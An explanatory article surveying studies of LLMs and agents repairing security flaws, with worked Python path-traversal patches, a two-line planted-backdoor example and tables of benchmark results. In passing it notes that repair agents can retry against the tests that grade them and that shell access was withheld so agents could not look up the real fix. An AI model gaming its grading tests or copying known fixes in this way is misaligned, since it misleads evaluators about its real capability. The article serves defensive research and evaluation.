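# Can a State-of-the-Art Language Model Remove Security Flaws from Code Without Breaking It?

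## What counts as removing a flaw without breaking the code?

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to remove security flaws from other software. Much of the current work relies on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and code that can write both. A developer can give an LLM a function, ask it to remove the security flaw and leave the rest working, and get back a rewritten function. The repair succeeds only if the flaw is gone and the code still does its job. A rewrite can meet either condition without meeting the other, and running the program once can't confirm either.

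### Flaws, planted code and patches

A *vulnerability* is an accidental flaw in code that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing length check or a login routine that accepts an empty password. The public catalogue CVE holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. A second catalogue, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), lists the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. One CWE entry can apply to many CVE records, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of the MITRE Corporation, the US non-profit that maintains the CWE list. For example, a carelessly built file path is CWE-22 wherever it occurs, and an instance of that mistake in a particular archive library gets its own CVE number.

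*Planted code* is malicious logic that somebody put into a program on purpose, often hoping nobody would notice. A classic case is the logic bomb, which MITRE's *CWE-511* defines as code that disrupts a program once a certain time passes or a certain condition holds. The entry lists system dates, random numbers and counters as typical *triggers*, the inputs or conditions that make planted code act. In its entry on embedded malicious code, MITRE warns that a serious attack can fit into one or two lines almost anywhere in an application, and gives the example of a developer who adds code that mails credit card numbers to the developer's own address. The rest of the program may work correctly. Someone repairing an accidental flaw often has a report of how to set it off, whereas whoever planted a logic bomb has good reason to keep the trigger secret.

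A *patch* is a change to code meant to remove a flaw. It does not always belong where the problem appears. *SoK* (2025), a survey of repair methods, notes that the lines containing a vulnerability may differ from the lines a programmer has to change. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler is supposed to pack the arguments of a function call into an array when there are 15 or more. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes failed to do so. The virtual machine that runs the compiled code then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have.

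The wrong constant is the *root cause*, and mruby's developers corrected it. An AI agent given the same bug added a type check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash. That check is a *symptom guard*, which blocks the reported failure but leaves the root cause in place. Other routines in the virtual machine still crashed on similar calls, and some calls that no longer crashed ran with the wrong arguments.

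### One prompt or an agent

A *single prompt* is one request to a model, which answers without running code or trying again. For example, in *Vul4Py*, a collection of 100 real Python vulnerabilities, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the model the vulnerable file, the CVE number and the line ranges that the human fix had changed, and asked for a patch in a standard format. This gives the model a lot of help with finding the flaw, but it still has to work out from reading alone what its new code will do.

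An *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools. It can search a project's files, edit them, run commands, read the error messages and try again, so it can test its patch against the known attack before submitting it. This is a large advantage, but Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) point out in *P2Patch* that repair systems often use the same evidence to build a patch and to judge it. An agent that retries until one particular attack fails may produce a patch that stops little besides that attack.

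### Tests, and what decides them

The known attack is usually a *proof of concept* (PoC), an input or script that shows a vulnerability can be triggered. It demonstrates only one way to trigger the flaw in one environment, but anybody can rerun it. Developers can turn it into a *security test*, which fails while the flaw is present and passes once it is gone. An attack can also fail because the program no longer builds, so Iranmanesh and colleagues record each run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive to avoid counting such failures as repairs.

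A *functional test* checks that legitimate behaviour still works. A *regression* is a failure, after a change, of legitimate behaviour that worked before it. Every entry in the Vul4Py collection has a security test, which must fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix, and the project's own functional tests, which must pass on both. Bui and colleagues ran six repair systems built on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The systems produced 119 patches that stopped the exploit, but 15 of those failed the functional tests and would have counted as successes if only the security test had been used.

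The quality of the functional tests matters a good deal. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that coordinates several LLM agents. For the vulnerabilities that the evaluation intended the system to fix, the paper reports that 1 of 33 patches seemed right but was wrong. For unintended vulnerabilities, which had no well-designed functional tests, the figure was 10 of 14. One of the wrong patches stopped a crash by wrapping a data parser in a catch-all error handler, but it didn't fix the faulty parsing.

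Every test needs a way to tell right output from wrong, which testers call a *test oracle*. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. To test it on 1900, the tester must know that 1900 was not a leap year. There is a published rule for leap years, but for most programs nobody has written down the right output for every input, so testers use substitutes. One is to treat the code's current behavior as correct. This catches later changes but, as Mughal and Bilal note, it cannot catch an existing bug, which is a problem when the goal is to remove one. Another is *differential testing*, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. In patch testing, the second version is often a *reference patch*, a trusted fix against which testers compare other patches.

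For some flaws, a crash can serve as the oracle. A *sanitizer* is a tool that developers build into a test version of a program to detect errors such as reads outside the permitted memory. When an error occurs, it stops the program and produces a report. Sanitizers work well with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find failures. When Meta introduced its AutoPatchBench benchmark in 2025, it illustrated this with a short C function that copies its input into an eight-byte buffer without checking the length. A fuzzer soon generates a longer input, which crashes the program. Meta's sample patch copies at most seven characters and adds the terminating zero byte that C requires. This method misses flaws that don't cause crashes. For example, if a stranger tricks a program into sending them the wrong file, a sanitizer doesn't detect an error because the program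 is doing a normal file read.

### The two conditions

A patch succeeds if it meets two conditions:

1. No input that exploited the old code still does so.
2. Every legitimate input gets the intended result.

Let *E* be the set of inputs that exploit the old program, *L* the set of legitimate inputs, and *I(x)* the intended result for input *x*. The patched program *P′* must not breach security on any *x* in *E*, and *P′(x)* must equal *I(x)* for every *x* in *L*. Some writers, including Wheeler in the OpenSSF guide *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, also require that a fix introduce no other vulnerabilities. The first two conditions cover this third requirement only if "legitimate" is read broadly enough to include malformed input, for which the intended result is a proper refusal.

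Evaluations measure much less than this. *MemRepair* (2026), which describes another repair agent, defines the task formally: every test in the project's suite that passed before the patch must pass after it, and the one supplied PoC must stop working. This definition covers a single exploiting input and only those legitimate inputs for which somebody wrote a test. *SoK* calls a patch that passes checks like these only *plausible*. The gap matters in practice, since Shen and colleagues found that the three best of 11 agents defeated the supplied PoC in over 97% of tasks but solved only about half under fuller checks. It will never close completely because, as Meta notes, program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike.

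The word "intended" in the second condition needs defending, because "the same result as before" would be much easier to test. Running the old program gives an answer to compare against for any input, so nobody has to write one down. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) presents a checker based on this idea. It runs the old and patched programs on inputs that did not crash the old one, and flags the patch if they behave differently.

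The checker also flags correct patches. One of Sarker and Lahiri's cases comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The old code released a block of memory if an operation returned a status of zero, meaning success, and then used that memory. The developers had meant to release it on failure, when the status is negative. Their fix tests for a negative status, which prevents the crash. It also makes the program stop and report the error on failure, where the old one carried on. This change was deliberate and correct, even though no crash had ever occurred on those inputs. Using test inputs written by the model Claude Opus 4.6, the checker flagged 18% of 134 correct patches (the developers' own fixes and equivalents of them). Sarker and Lahiri attribute 29% of these alarms to the limits of their comparison method, so deliberate changes by developers are the likely reason for most of the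 rest.

Meta's eight-byte buffer raises the same issue on a smaller scale. An eight-letter word needs nine bytes, counting the terminator, so the old code wrote one byte too many but quite possibly still printed the word correctly. The patched code prints seven letters. Whether that is a regression depends on whether the function was supposed to accept eight-letter words, which the code doesn't show. If it was, a larger buffer would have been the better patch. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that a system has one true oracle, since one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's or from a user's. It suggests that, for practical purposes, the author of a change can decide.

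With two conditions, each of which a patch may meet or miss, there are four outcomes.

| | Legitimate behaviour preserved | Legitimate behaviour broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw removed** | A correct patch | Secure, with a regression |
| **Flaw survives** | Still exploitable, nothing looks wrong | Still exploitable, with a regression |

A model can trivially remove a flaw by deleting the function, or preserve all of the code's behaviour by returning it unchanged. A success rate that measures only flaw removal or only preserved behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a model's skill at repair.

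Deleting a feature can also be hard to notice. Sarker and Lahiri describe another flaw in OpenSC, where the program converted a name to a number and used it as a position in a table without checking that the table was that long. They made faulty patches by altering the developers' fix. One of these reversed a condition, so the program rejected every name it could read, and a function meant to create files from valid names created none. The PoC no longer worked because its name was among those rejected. The project still built, and its existing tests passed.

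### One function, three patches

A short Python function shows how the outcomes differ. It joins a base directory and a user-supplied file name, then returns the file's contents.

```python
import os

def read_report(base, name):
    path = os.path.join(base, name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

Suppose the code runs on Linux, `base` is `/srv/reports`, and legitimate names refer to files at any depth below that directory, such as `summary.txt` or `2026/q1.txt`. An attacker controls only the name, and the directory contains no symbolic links (entries that redirect to another location).

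The function has a *path traversal* vulnerability. In a path, `..` means "one directory up", so the PoC in the bug report, `../secrets.txt`, leads to `/srv/secrets.txt`, outside the base. MITRE's *CWE-22* describes both this relative form and an absolute one, in which the attacker supplies a complete path such as `/etc/passwd`. The absolute form also works here because `join` ignores everything before an absolute segment, according to the manual page for *os.path*, Python's module for handling file paths. Joining `/srv/reports` and `/etc/passwd` therefore gives `/etc/passwd`.

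The first patch refuses any name that has `..` as one of its parts:

```python
    if ".." in name.split("/"):
        raise ValueError("invalid name")
    path = os.path.join(base, name)
```

This stops the PoC and serves both legitimate names, but it doesn't block `/etc/passwd`, which contains no dots. MITRE advises against relying only on a search for known bad inputs, because the search is likely to miss at least one.

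The second patch keeps only the last part of the name:

```python
    path = os.path.join(base, os.path.basename(name))
```

Now `../secrets.txt` becomes `secrets.txt` and `/etc/passwd` becomes `passwd`, and the function looks for both inside the base directory, where neither exists. This removes the flaw, but `2026/q1.txt` also becomes `q1.txt`, so the user gets an error. If the base directory contains another file called `q1.txt`, the user gets the wrong report with no error, which is arguably worse.

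The third patch works out where the path really leads and then checks that the destination lies inside the base:

```python
    root = os.path.realpath(base)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, path]) != root:
        raise ValueError("invalid name")
```

`realpath` resolves every `..` and every symbolic link, and `commonpath` returns the longest directory path that its arguments share. For `/srv/secrets.txt`, the shared path is `/srv`, which is not the base, so the function rejects the path. For `/srv/reports/2026/q1.txt`, the shared path is the base, so the function returns the file.

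| Name supplied | Original code | Refuse `..` | Keep last part | Resolve and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `../secrets.txt` (the PoC) | leaks | refused | not found | refused |
| `/etc/passwd` | leaks | **leaks** | not found | refused |
| `summary.txt` | returned | returned | returned | returned |
| `2026/q1.txt` | returned | returned | **not found** | returned |

All three patches stop the original PoC, so rerunning it doesn't distinguish them, and neither does a functional test that only reads `summary.txt`. Finding the flaw in the first patch requires a second security test that uses an absolute path, and finding the flaw in the second requires a functional test that uses a subdirectory. The pass criterion also matters, because the second patch would fail a security test that requires a `ValueError` on the PoC, even though nothing leaks. A better test checks that the secret contents are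 never returned.

None of the three patches produces the fourth outcome, but a slightly simpler version of the first one would. Many programmers would write the check as `if ".." in name`, without splitting the name into parts. That check blocks a harmless file called `q1..final.txt` and still allows access to `/etc/passwd`.

The third patch also has a similar but unsafe version, which replaces `commonpath` with a test of whether the resolved path starts with the text `/srv/reports`. This test accepts the name `../reports_old/q1.txt`, because it resolves to `/srv/reports_old/q1.txt`, which starts with that text but lies in a different directory. None of the four rows in the table would reveal the flaw. Human developers have shipped the same mistake. Iranmanesh and colleagues trace it in plexus-utils, a Java library widely used in the Maven build system. A fix in 2016 added a starts-with check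 to stop archives from writing files outside the target directory, but archives could still write to neighbouring directories whose names began with the same text until a second fix in 2025. Python's manual warns about the same problem in its older function `commonprefix`, which compares paths character by character, a method the manual calls "not secure" for finding a common path.

Even the third patch is correct only if it does what people want from the function. Without the assumption about symbolic links, an administrator might once have put a link called `archive` in the reports directory, pointing to an older disk. The original code would serve `archive/2019.txt`, but the third patch would follow the link, find that it leads outside the base, and refuse the request. That would be a regression if the administrator meant users to read those files, or a fix for a second hole if the link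 was a leftover. No test can determine which it is until somebody says what the link was for.

Planted code fits the same two conditions, with the trigger in the role of the exploiting input. Suppose that whoever wrote `read_report` had also slipped in two lines just before the file is opened:

```python
    if name == "2026/q0.txt":
        path = "/srv/keys/signing.pem"
```

With the third patch above these lines, every row of the table comes out as before, but anyone who knows the special name can still fetch a private key. There is no PoC to rerun, because only the author knows there is a flaw to report. For logic bombs, MITRE suggests measuring which lines of a program run during testing and closely inspecting the ones that never do. That would expose the second of these two lines, but it would not help if the author had written the same logic as a single table lookup that runs on every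 call.

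## How often does one prompt repair a function when the flaw is known?

In studies that ran real attacks against single-prompt patches, the best success rate ranged from 4% to 47%. The 4% comes from Vul4Py, the collection of 100 Python vulnerabilities, and the 47% from a study that covered 15 Java functions and ran no functional tests. The rates are hard to compare because the researchers gave their models different amounts of help, required different forms of answer and applied different checks. Most of the models are also old. A study from November 2026 used newer ones, and its best model repaired about 49% of vulnerabilities, but the model had three attempts at each and nobody ran the patches.

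Researchers usually tell a repair system where the flaw is. *Two Views, One Fix* (Frontzkowski, Iannone and Scandariato, 2026) compared 24 repair methods and found that 23 of the evaluations supplied the vulnerable lines or function, or took the location from an exploit or a crash report. Single-prompt studies range from giving the model exact line numbers to telling it only that the code contains a vulnerability, and one study did not tell it even that.

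### One Java function at a time

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) comes closest to testing a single prompt without extra help. Garg and Degiovanni took 15 real vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a collection of Java vulnerabilities with security tests, and gave 14 models only the vulnerable function. In the prompt, they said that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and asked for the repaired function, adding "Do not make any other changes to the source code". Each model got one attempt per function. They then replaced the original function with the model's answer, rebuilt the project and ran the security tests.

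Mistral 8x7B fixed 7 of the 15 functions, the most of any model. GPT-4 fixed 6 and GPT-4o fixed 5. Together, all 14 models fixed only 8 different functions, because they mostly succeeded on the same ones. Without functional tests, we can't tell how many of these patches broke something else.

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) did include functional tests, using 64 vulnerabilities from the same collection. The prompt identified the type of flaw by its CWE number and instructed the model to preserve all original functionality and return only the corrected code. The model made five attempts at each vulnerability, producing 319 patches because one run timed out. It never ran code or saw the result of an earlier attempt, so each patch came from a single prompt. The paper identifies the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in others.

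| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the security and functional tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Fails both | 164 | 51.4% |
| Doesn't compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Passes the functional tests but is still exploitable | 33 | 10.3% |
| Stops the exploit but fails functional tests | 1 | 0.3% |

The 24.8% is the share of answers that worked. The share of vulnerabilities with at least one working answer out of five can't be lower than that, and is probably higher.

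Only 80 patches stopped the exploit, but 79 of those also passed every functional test, so the hard part was removing the flaw. The 51.4% sounds worse than it is, because failing a single functional test counts as breaking the program. Three quarters of all 319 patches passed at least 96.8% as many tests as the developers' fix, so at least half of the 164 patches in that 51.4% must have done so too. Al-Maamari attributes 143 of the 164 to a wrong repair strategy, 17 to breaking the rules other code follows when it uses the function, and 4 to removing too much.

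To measure partial success, Al-Maamari gives each patch a Security Repair Score:

SRS = *C* × (0.5 *S* + 0.5 *F*)

Here *C* is 1 if the patch compiles and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is 0 if the security test fails. If the test passes, *S* is 1, less a deduction for any remaining warnings from Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns. *F* is the number of functional tests passed, divided by the number that the developers' fix passes. The mean was 0.83 for *F*, 0.25 for *S* and 0.54 for the whole score. The average patch therefore scored only slightly higher than the unchanged vulnerable code would, which is about 0.5 because that code compiles and still does its job.

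The scores cluster around 0.5 and 1, with only one patch between 0.8 and 1. The scoring method produces most of this gap. A patch that blocks nine attacks out of ten gets the same *S* as untouched code if the security test uses the tenth, so the score doesn't measure how close a failed patch came to fixing the flaw. This weakens Al-Maamari's conclusion that security repair is an all-or-nothing ability and that refining the prompt after a failure is unlikely to help.

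Repair rates varied widely by type of flaw. The model repaired infinite loops in 45% of attempts, unsafe handling of external references in XML files in 40%, path traversal (the flaw in the `read_report` example) in 20%, and permission errors in 15%. None of the 40 patches for faulty input validation worked, although 95% of them compiled. Each rate is based on 20 to 40 patches, with five patches per vulnerability, so it covers only four to eight vulnerabilities. The model was also less successful on flaws that had needed a larger human patch, but the length and branching of the code made no clear difference.

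### Whole files and strict formats

Two Python studies gave the model a whole file and asked for a *unified diff*, which lists the lines to remove and add, with line numbers and a few unchanged lines for context. A separate tool then applies the changes. If the model gets the line numbers or context wrong, the tool may reject a correct repair.

*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 23 Python vulnerabilities with working exploits. A repair counted if the exploit worked on the old program and failed on the patched one. There were no functional tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 5 of the 23, DeepSeek R1 repaired 4 and GPT-4o repaired none. On average, the models repaired about 7%.

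This was harder than the Java tests in one way, because the prompt asked the model to look for errors or vulnerabilities and allowed it to reply that the code needed no change. Models often gave that reply, and the most common reason for failure was not finding the flaw. DeepSeek V3 declined to patch 20 of the 23 files, but the three patches it wrote all worked. All three fixed the same mistake, an unsafe way of loading YAML files, which a programmer can sometimes fix by replacing one function call.

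The diff format also caused failures, and none of GPT-4o's diffs applied cleanly. Wang and colleagues also tried naming the vulnerability type, telling the model to reason step by step, and including a sample vulnerability with its correct patch, but none of these helped reliably.

Bui and colleagues got an even lower rate in Vul4Py, although their prompt included the line ranges of the human fix. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 5 patches out of 100 that passed both the security and the functional tests, and two reviewers judged 4 of them equivalent to the developers' fix. GPT-4o produced none. The size of the repairs may partly explain the low rate, since the median human fix added or removed 65 lines.

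Bui and colleagues then gave the same hints to three agents that ran on the same Claude model. OpenHands produced 41 correct patches, Trae Agent 29 and SWE-agent 22. This suggests that a model that fails at first can succeed on later attempts, at least when it can see test results. OpenHands took about 8 minutes and cost $1.32 per vulnerability, while a single prompt took 6 seconds and cost about 5 cents.

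The comparison probably overstates how much better the agents were at repair itself, for two reasons. First, the agents could keep retrying against the tests that would score them. They don't seem to have exploited this much, since the reviewers upheld 92 of the 97 agent patches that passed. Second, an agent could correct an edit that failed, while the single-prompt model had to write a valid diff without feedback. Bui and colleagues did not sort the failed attempts by cause, so it's unclear how many of Claude's 95 failures were bad repairs and how many were invalid diffs.

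Using an agent did not help every model. When Wang and colleagues ran their models in SWE-agent, DeepSeek V3's repairs rose from 3 to 6, but DeepSeek R1's fell from 4 to 1.

### Newer models and textbook flaws

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all since replaced the models that these studies tested. The newest results without tools come from *Not Just Any Example* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the commercial model GPT-6 Luna and three models with downloadable weights on 291 C and C++ repair tasks. Each model saw only the vulnerable functions, with no description of the flaw or hint about its location. It answered two requests in the same conversation, first for a repair plan and then for the corrected code, without running any code.

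GPT-6 Luna repaired about 49% of the cases overall, and the best of the other models, gpt-oss-120b, repaired about 46%. GPT-6 Luna repaired 65.8% of the easy cases, where the developers had made a short change in one place. It repaired 39.3% of the medium cases and 37.0% of the hard ones, which involved several functions or larger, scattered edits.

These figures count a case as repaired if any of three attempts succeeded, which is more generous than counting single attempts. GPT-6 Luna itself judged the patches by comparing each one with the developers' fix, and wasn't told which model had written it. It accepted a patch if it blocked the same dangerous path and had an equivalent effect on the program's flow. Liu and colleagues reviewed 60 accepted patches and agreed that 55 did block the path. The judge could also have rejected good patches that work differently from the developers' fix,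 and nobody tested for regressions. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between this 49% and the 4% from Vul4Py comes from better models.

The repair plans give some idea of why attempts fail. Averaged over the four models, only a third of the plans identified both the unsafe operation and the missing protection. In one case, a Linux kernel function filled in two fields of a structure and then copied the whole structure to a user's program, including a 16-byte name field that held leftover data from memory. With three unrelated fixes in its prompt as examples, GLM-4.5-Air added a check on the destination pointer, which did not stop the leak. When Liu and colleagues supplied related examples, the model cleared the structure before filling it in, as the developers had done.

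Related examples raised the average repair rate of the four models from 37.9% to 49.2%, while random examples gave 36.9%. But Liu and colleagues searched for the related examples using the developers' actual fix, which nobody has when a vulnerability is new. Searching with the model's own draft fix instead kept part of the gain.

Repair rates are much higher for textbook flaws. *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024) reported that ChatGPT fixed 67 of 88 C and C++ examples from the CWE website, though it struggled with flaws from real projects. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), models repaired 77% of cases on average, and the best model repaired 90%. That study used pattern matching to check that the insecure code was gone and the expected secure code was present. Models did best where a library offers one standard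 remedy, such as a strong password hash or a secure source of random numbers. These results show that models know the standard remedies, but pattern matching doesn't show that the patched program resists attack.

| Study | Best model | Code and help given | Check | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Degiovanni | Mistral 8x7B | One Java function, said to be vulnerable | Security tests | 7 of 15 |
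| Al-Maamari | Gemini Flash (version unclear) | Java code, type of flaw | Security and functional tests | 79 of 319 patches |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole Python file, no hint | Original exploit | 5 of 23 |
| Bui and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Whole Python file, CVE number, line ranges | Both kinds of test, then human review | 4 of 100 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | C or C++ functions, no description or location | GPT-6 Luna's comparison with the developers' fix | About 49% of 291, in three attempts |

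### Repair or recall?

The real vulnerabilities in these studies and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen the answers during training. One of Garg and Degiovanni's cases raises this concern. It involves ESAPI, a Java security library whose encryption let attackers tamper with data. The official patch changes two lines, and all 14 models reproduced those lines exactly. They may have remembered the patch, or they may have known the usual advice, since the patch switches to a standard encryption mode that detects tampering.

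Al-Maamari and Bui et al. both argue that memorization can't explain their results, because the success rates are so low. The low rates show that the models haven't memorized most of the fixes, but the few successes could still come from memorization.

The evidence is better for an older kind of repair model, which researchers make by *fine-tuning* an existing language model, or training it further, on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. In *Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Han, Kwak and colleagues (2026) studied three of these models, VulRepair, VulMaster and VulAdvisor, all based on the code model CodeT5. They rewrote the test functions without changing what the code does, for example by giving the parameters random names or inserting code that never runs. A model that had learned to repair the flaw should do equally well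 on the original and rewritten functions.

Han and colleagues measured how often each model's answer exactly matched the developers' fix. Renaming the parameters reduced this rate from 18.3% to 12.0% for VulRepair, from 20.5% to 12.5% for VulMaster and from 23.3% to 15.2% for VulAdvisor. Exact match gives no credit for an equivalent fix written differently. Still, just inserting a comment lowered the models' rates by between 3.6 and 5.1 percentage points, which is hard to explain if they were following the logic of the code.

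The original scores were also too high. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split of the data puts some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set. For over 85% of the exact matches by VulRepair and VulMaster, the training data included another function with the same mistake fixed at the same time. When Han and colleagues trained the two models on older fixes and tested them on newer ones, each model's exact matches fell to about 5%.

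They then built L-AVRBench, a set of 70 vulnerable C and C++ functions with security and functional tests, and allowed 36 attempts per function. VulMaster passed both kinds of test on 15 functions, VulAdvisor on 5 and VulRepair on 4. The researchers read the patches for these 24 successes and found only 6 reasonable repairs. Half of the 24 patches removed the vulnerability but changed the function's intended behavior.

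So these three models had learned surface patterns to a large extent. They are much smaller than GPT-4o or Claude, and the result may not apply to those models. The nearest test of general models is the other half of Garg and Degiovanni's study, which used 41 artificial vulnerabilities. Earlier researchers had made these by having a model alter the repaired code and keeping only the variants that failed the security tests in the same way as the original flaw. In one, the developers' fix checks a newly built URL for `..`, while the altered version checks only the name of the parameter and so no longer protects anything.

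Between them, the 14 models fixed 8 of the 15 real flaws but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones. This fits the idea that models partly rely on remembered fixes, but 17 of the artificial flaws derive from just two real vulnerabilities, and no model fixed any of the 17. Without them, the figure is 10 of 24, which is much closer to the rate for real flaws. The gap was wider for individual models. GPT-4o, for example, fixed 5 real flaws and only 2 artificial ones. Memory could explain this, but it may also be that a function looks safe when it already contains something like a security check.

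### What a single function hides

Some failures are due more to missing context than to the model. The `read_report` function from earlier is vulnerable if even one caller passes it whatever a user typed. If every caller picks the file name from a fixed menu, an attacker can't exploit the function, and a patch is at most a precaution. The function's own code doesn't show which is the case, because projects differ on whether the caller or the function validates input. Al-Maamari similarly suggests that the 0% on input validation arises because what counts as valid depends on the application.

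Whether the patch breaks anything also depends on the function's callers. The correct version of `read_report` raises a `ValueError` when it refuses a name. If the calling code handles missing files but not this error, a bad name that used to produce a "not found" message might now crash the request.

Recognizing a flaw can also require reading the functions that the code calls. *VULPO* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerabilities, gives an example from the Linux kernel, CVE-2025-21982. A driver function uses the result of a helper without checking whether it is null (points to nothing). The helper's signature doesn't show that the result can be null, so a reader has to read both the helper and the function it calls, which may return null when the computer runs out of memory. The small model Qwen3-4B consistently classified such code as safe when given only the driver function. *Beyond Function-Level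 Analysis* (2026) describes two more real cases where the fix looks trivial but the function alone doesn't reveal the flaw. One of these flaws depends on how different parts of the program run at the same time.

A repair may also need variables, functions or constants defined outside the code the model is given. Han and colleagues found that the developers' fix used an outside variable or function in 61% to 70% of cases in three of four C and C++ datasets, and in 28% of cases in the fourth. A model can sometimes repair the code without them. For one vulnerability, the official fix uses the constant `PLSTATE_INIT`, which another file defines as 1. Without access to this constant, VulMaster tested whether the state was 0 instead. Han and colleagues accepted the repair because the state can only be 0 or 1 in that function.

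Other outside information has no such substitute. Apache Batik, a Java library for SVG images, had a flaw that let a malicious image read files from the computer (CVE-2017-5662). A full repair has to change a setting in the code to turn off a feature and upgrade the library in the project's build file, because some older versions ignore the setting. Most of Garg and Degiovanni's models changed the setting, but none changed the build file, which they were not given, and the attack still worked.

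A project's conventions can matter in the same way. The network analyser Wireshark has its own system for releasing memory after it finishes with a file, and one of its functions allocated memory outside that system. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B added irrelevant length checks instead of fixing this. When they gave it a patch from elsewhere in Wireshark that used the project's system, the model used that system too.

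Some benchmarks leave out the hardest of these cases. L-AVRBench includes only vulnerabilities that developers fixed within one function, because the models Han and colleagues tested work on one function at a time. Success rates on such a set are likely higher than on vulnerabilities in general.

Showing the model more code doesn't always help. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compared repairs of ordinary bugs when the prompt included more or less of the surrounding code. The extra code made the results worse in 61 of 177 comparisons. One bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, needed a small change in one file. The model made that change when the prompt contained only the relevant files, but when more related files were added, it edited a part of the library that had nothing to do with the bug.

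## What changes when the model must find the flaw itself?

A request to find and remove a flaw combines three tasks: deciding whether the code is flawed, locating the mistake, and repairing it. Most of the single-prompt studies did the first task for the model. A model that must do all three can miss the flaw, however skilled it is at repair. It can also see a flaw in sound code and edit it needlessly. A benchmark that contains only vulnerable code can measure missed flaws but not needless edits to sound code.

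### The same vulnerabilities with less help

In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro (2026) gave models different amounts of help with the same flaws. The benchmark, CVE-Bench, consists of 20 real vulnerabilities from 18 Python projects. Two older benchmarks share the name. One, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), tests whether agents can exploit vulnerabilities, and the other, by Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025), tests repair on a different set of vulnerabilities.

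Each vulnerability came with three versions of the task:

- *Advisory*: the full published description of the vulnerability, which sometimes names the file and function.
- *Diagnose*: a report of what an attacker can do, with no location.
- *Locate*: the file and function, with no more than a hint of what is wrong.

Five models attempted each version once, for 300 runs in total. Three came from OpenAI and two, the Laguna models, came from the company Poolside. They worked as agents that could search, read and edit files and run the project's tests, but they had no shell for running other commands. Each run had a limit of 20 turns. A patch succeeded if it passed hidden security tests and the project's existing tests.

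| Model | Advisory (of 20) | Diagnose (of 20) | Locate (of 20) | Total (of 60) | Runs with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 11 | 8 | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Laguna-M.1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | 6 |

In 100 runs each, the five models together succeeded 49 times with the full advisory, 39 with only the exploit report and 36 with only the location. Less help made the task somewhat harder, and with 20 vulnerabilities, the differences for any one model could be chance. GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better without a location than with the full advisory. Gatti Pinheiro argues that genuine security reasoning would show up in the location-only version and "mostly doesn't". That seems too harsh on GPT-5.5, which solved 10 of the 20 with only the location and just two more with the full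 advisory.

In all three versions, the agent was told that there was something to fix, so the benchmark tests whether it can locate and repair a flaw, but not whether it can decide if code is flawed.

GPT-5.5 would probably have succeeded more often without the 20-turn limit, since it averaged 19.3 tool calls per run and often ran out of turns before editing anything. In one run, the flaw let people log in with an unverified email address. GPT-5.5 opened the right file on its third turn, where a two-line check would have fixed the flaw, but it decided that the check must belong in another file and read about 1,400 lines of that file. Later it searched the project for `email_verified` and found nothing, because the missing check was the flaw. In another run, it worked out that a parser needed limits on the number and size of headers, but it only added settings for those limits on its last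 turn and never wrote the code to enforce them.

Gatti Pinheiro left out the shell because agents can use one to look up the real fix in the project's history or online. The Laguna models tried to call a shell anyway, in 13 and 9 of their 60 runs each, and wasted turns on the errors. Some of the gap between the two companies' models may therefore come from the setup. Gatti Pinheiro reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano each beat both Laguna models by a statistically significant margin, but the calculation treats 60 runs on 20 vulnerabilities as 60 separate tasks.

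GPT-5.5 broke existing behaviour least often, but it also left the code unchanged in more than a quarter of its runs, and those runs couldn't break anything.

The most worrying patch came from GPT-5.4-mini, which was working from an exploit report for JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks. The flaw was in JupyterHub's defence against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor has logged in. The defence exempted too many kinds of request. The model found the right file and saw that the exemptions were too broad, but it removed the exemption for page navigation and left the one that attackers could use, for requests in the browser's `no-cors` mode. The patch passed all the existing tests even though the flaw could still be exploited.

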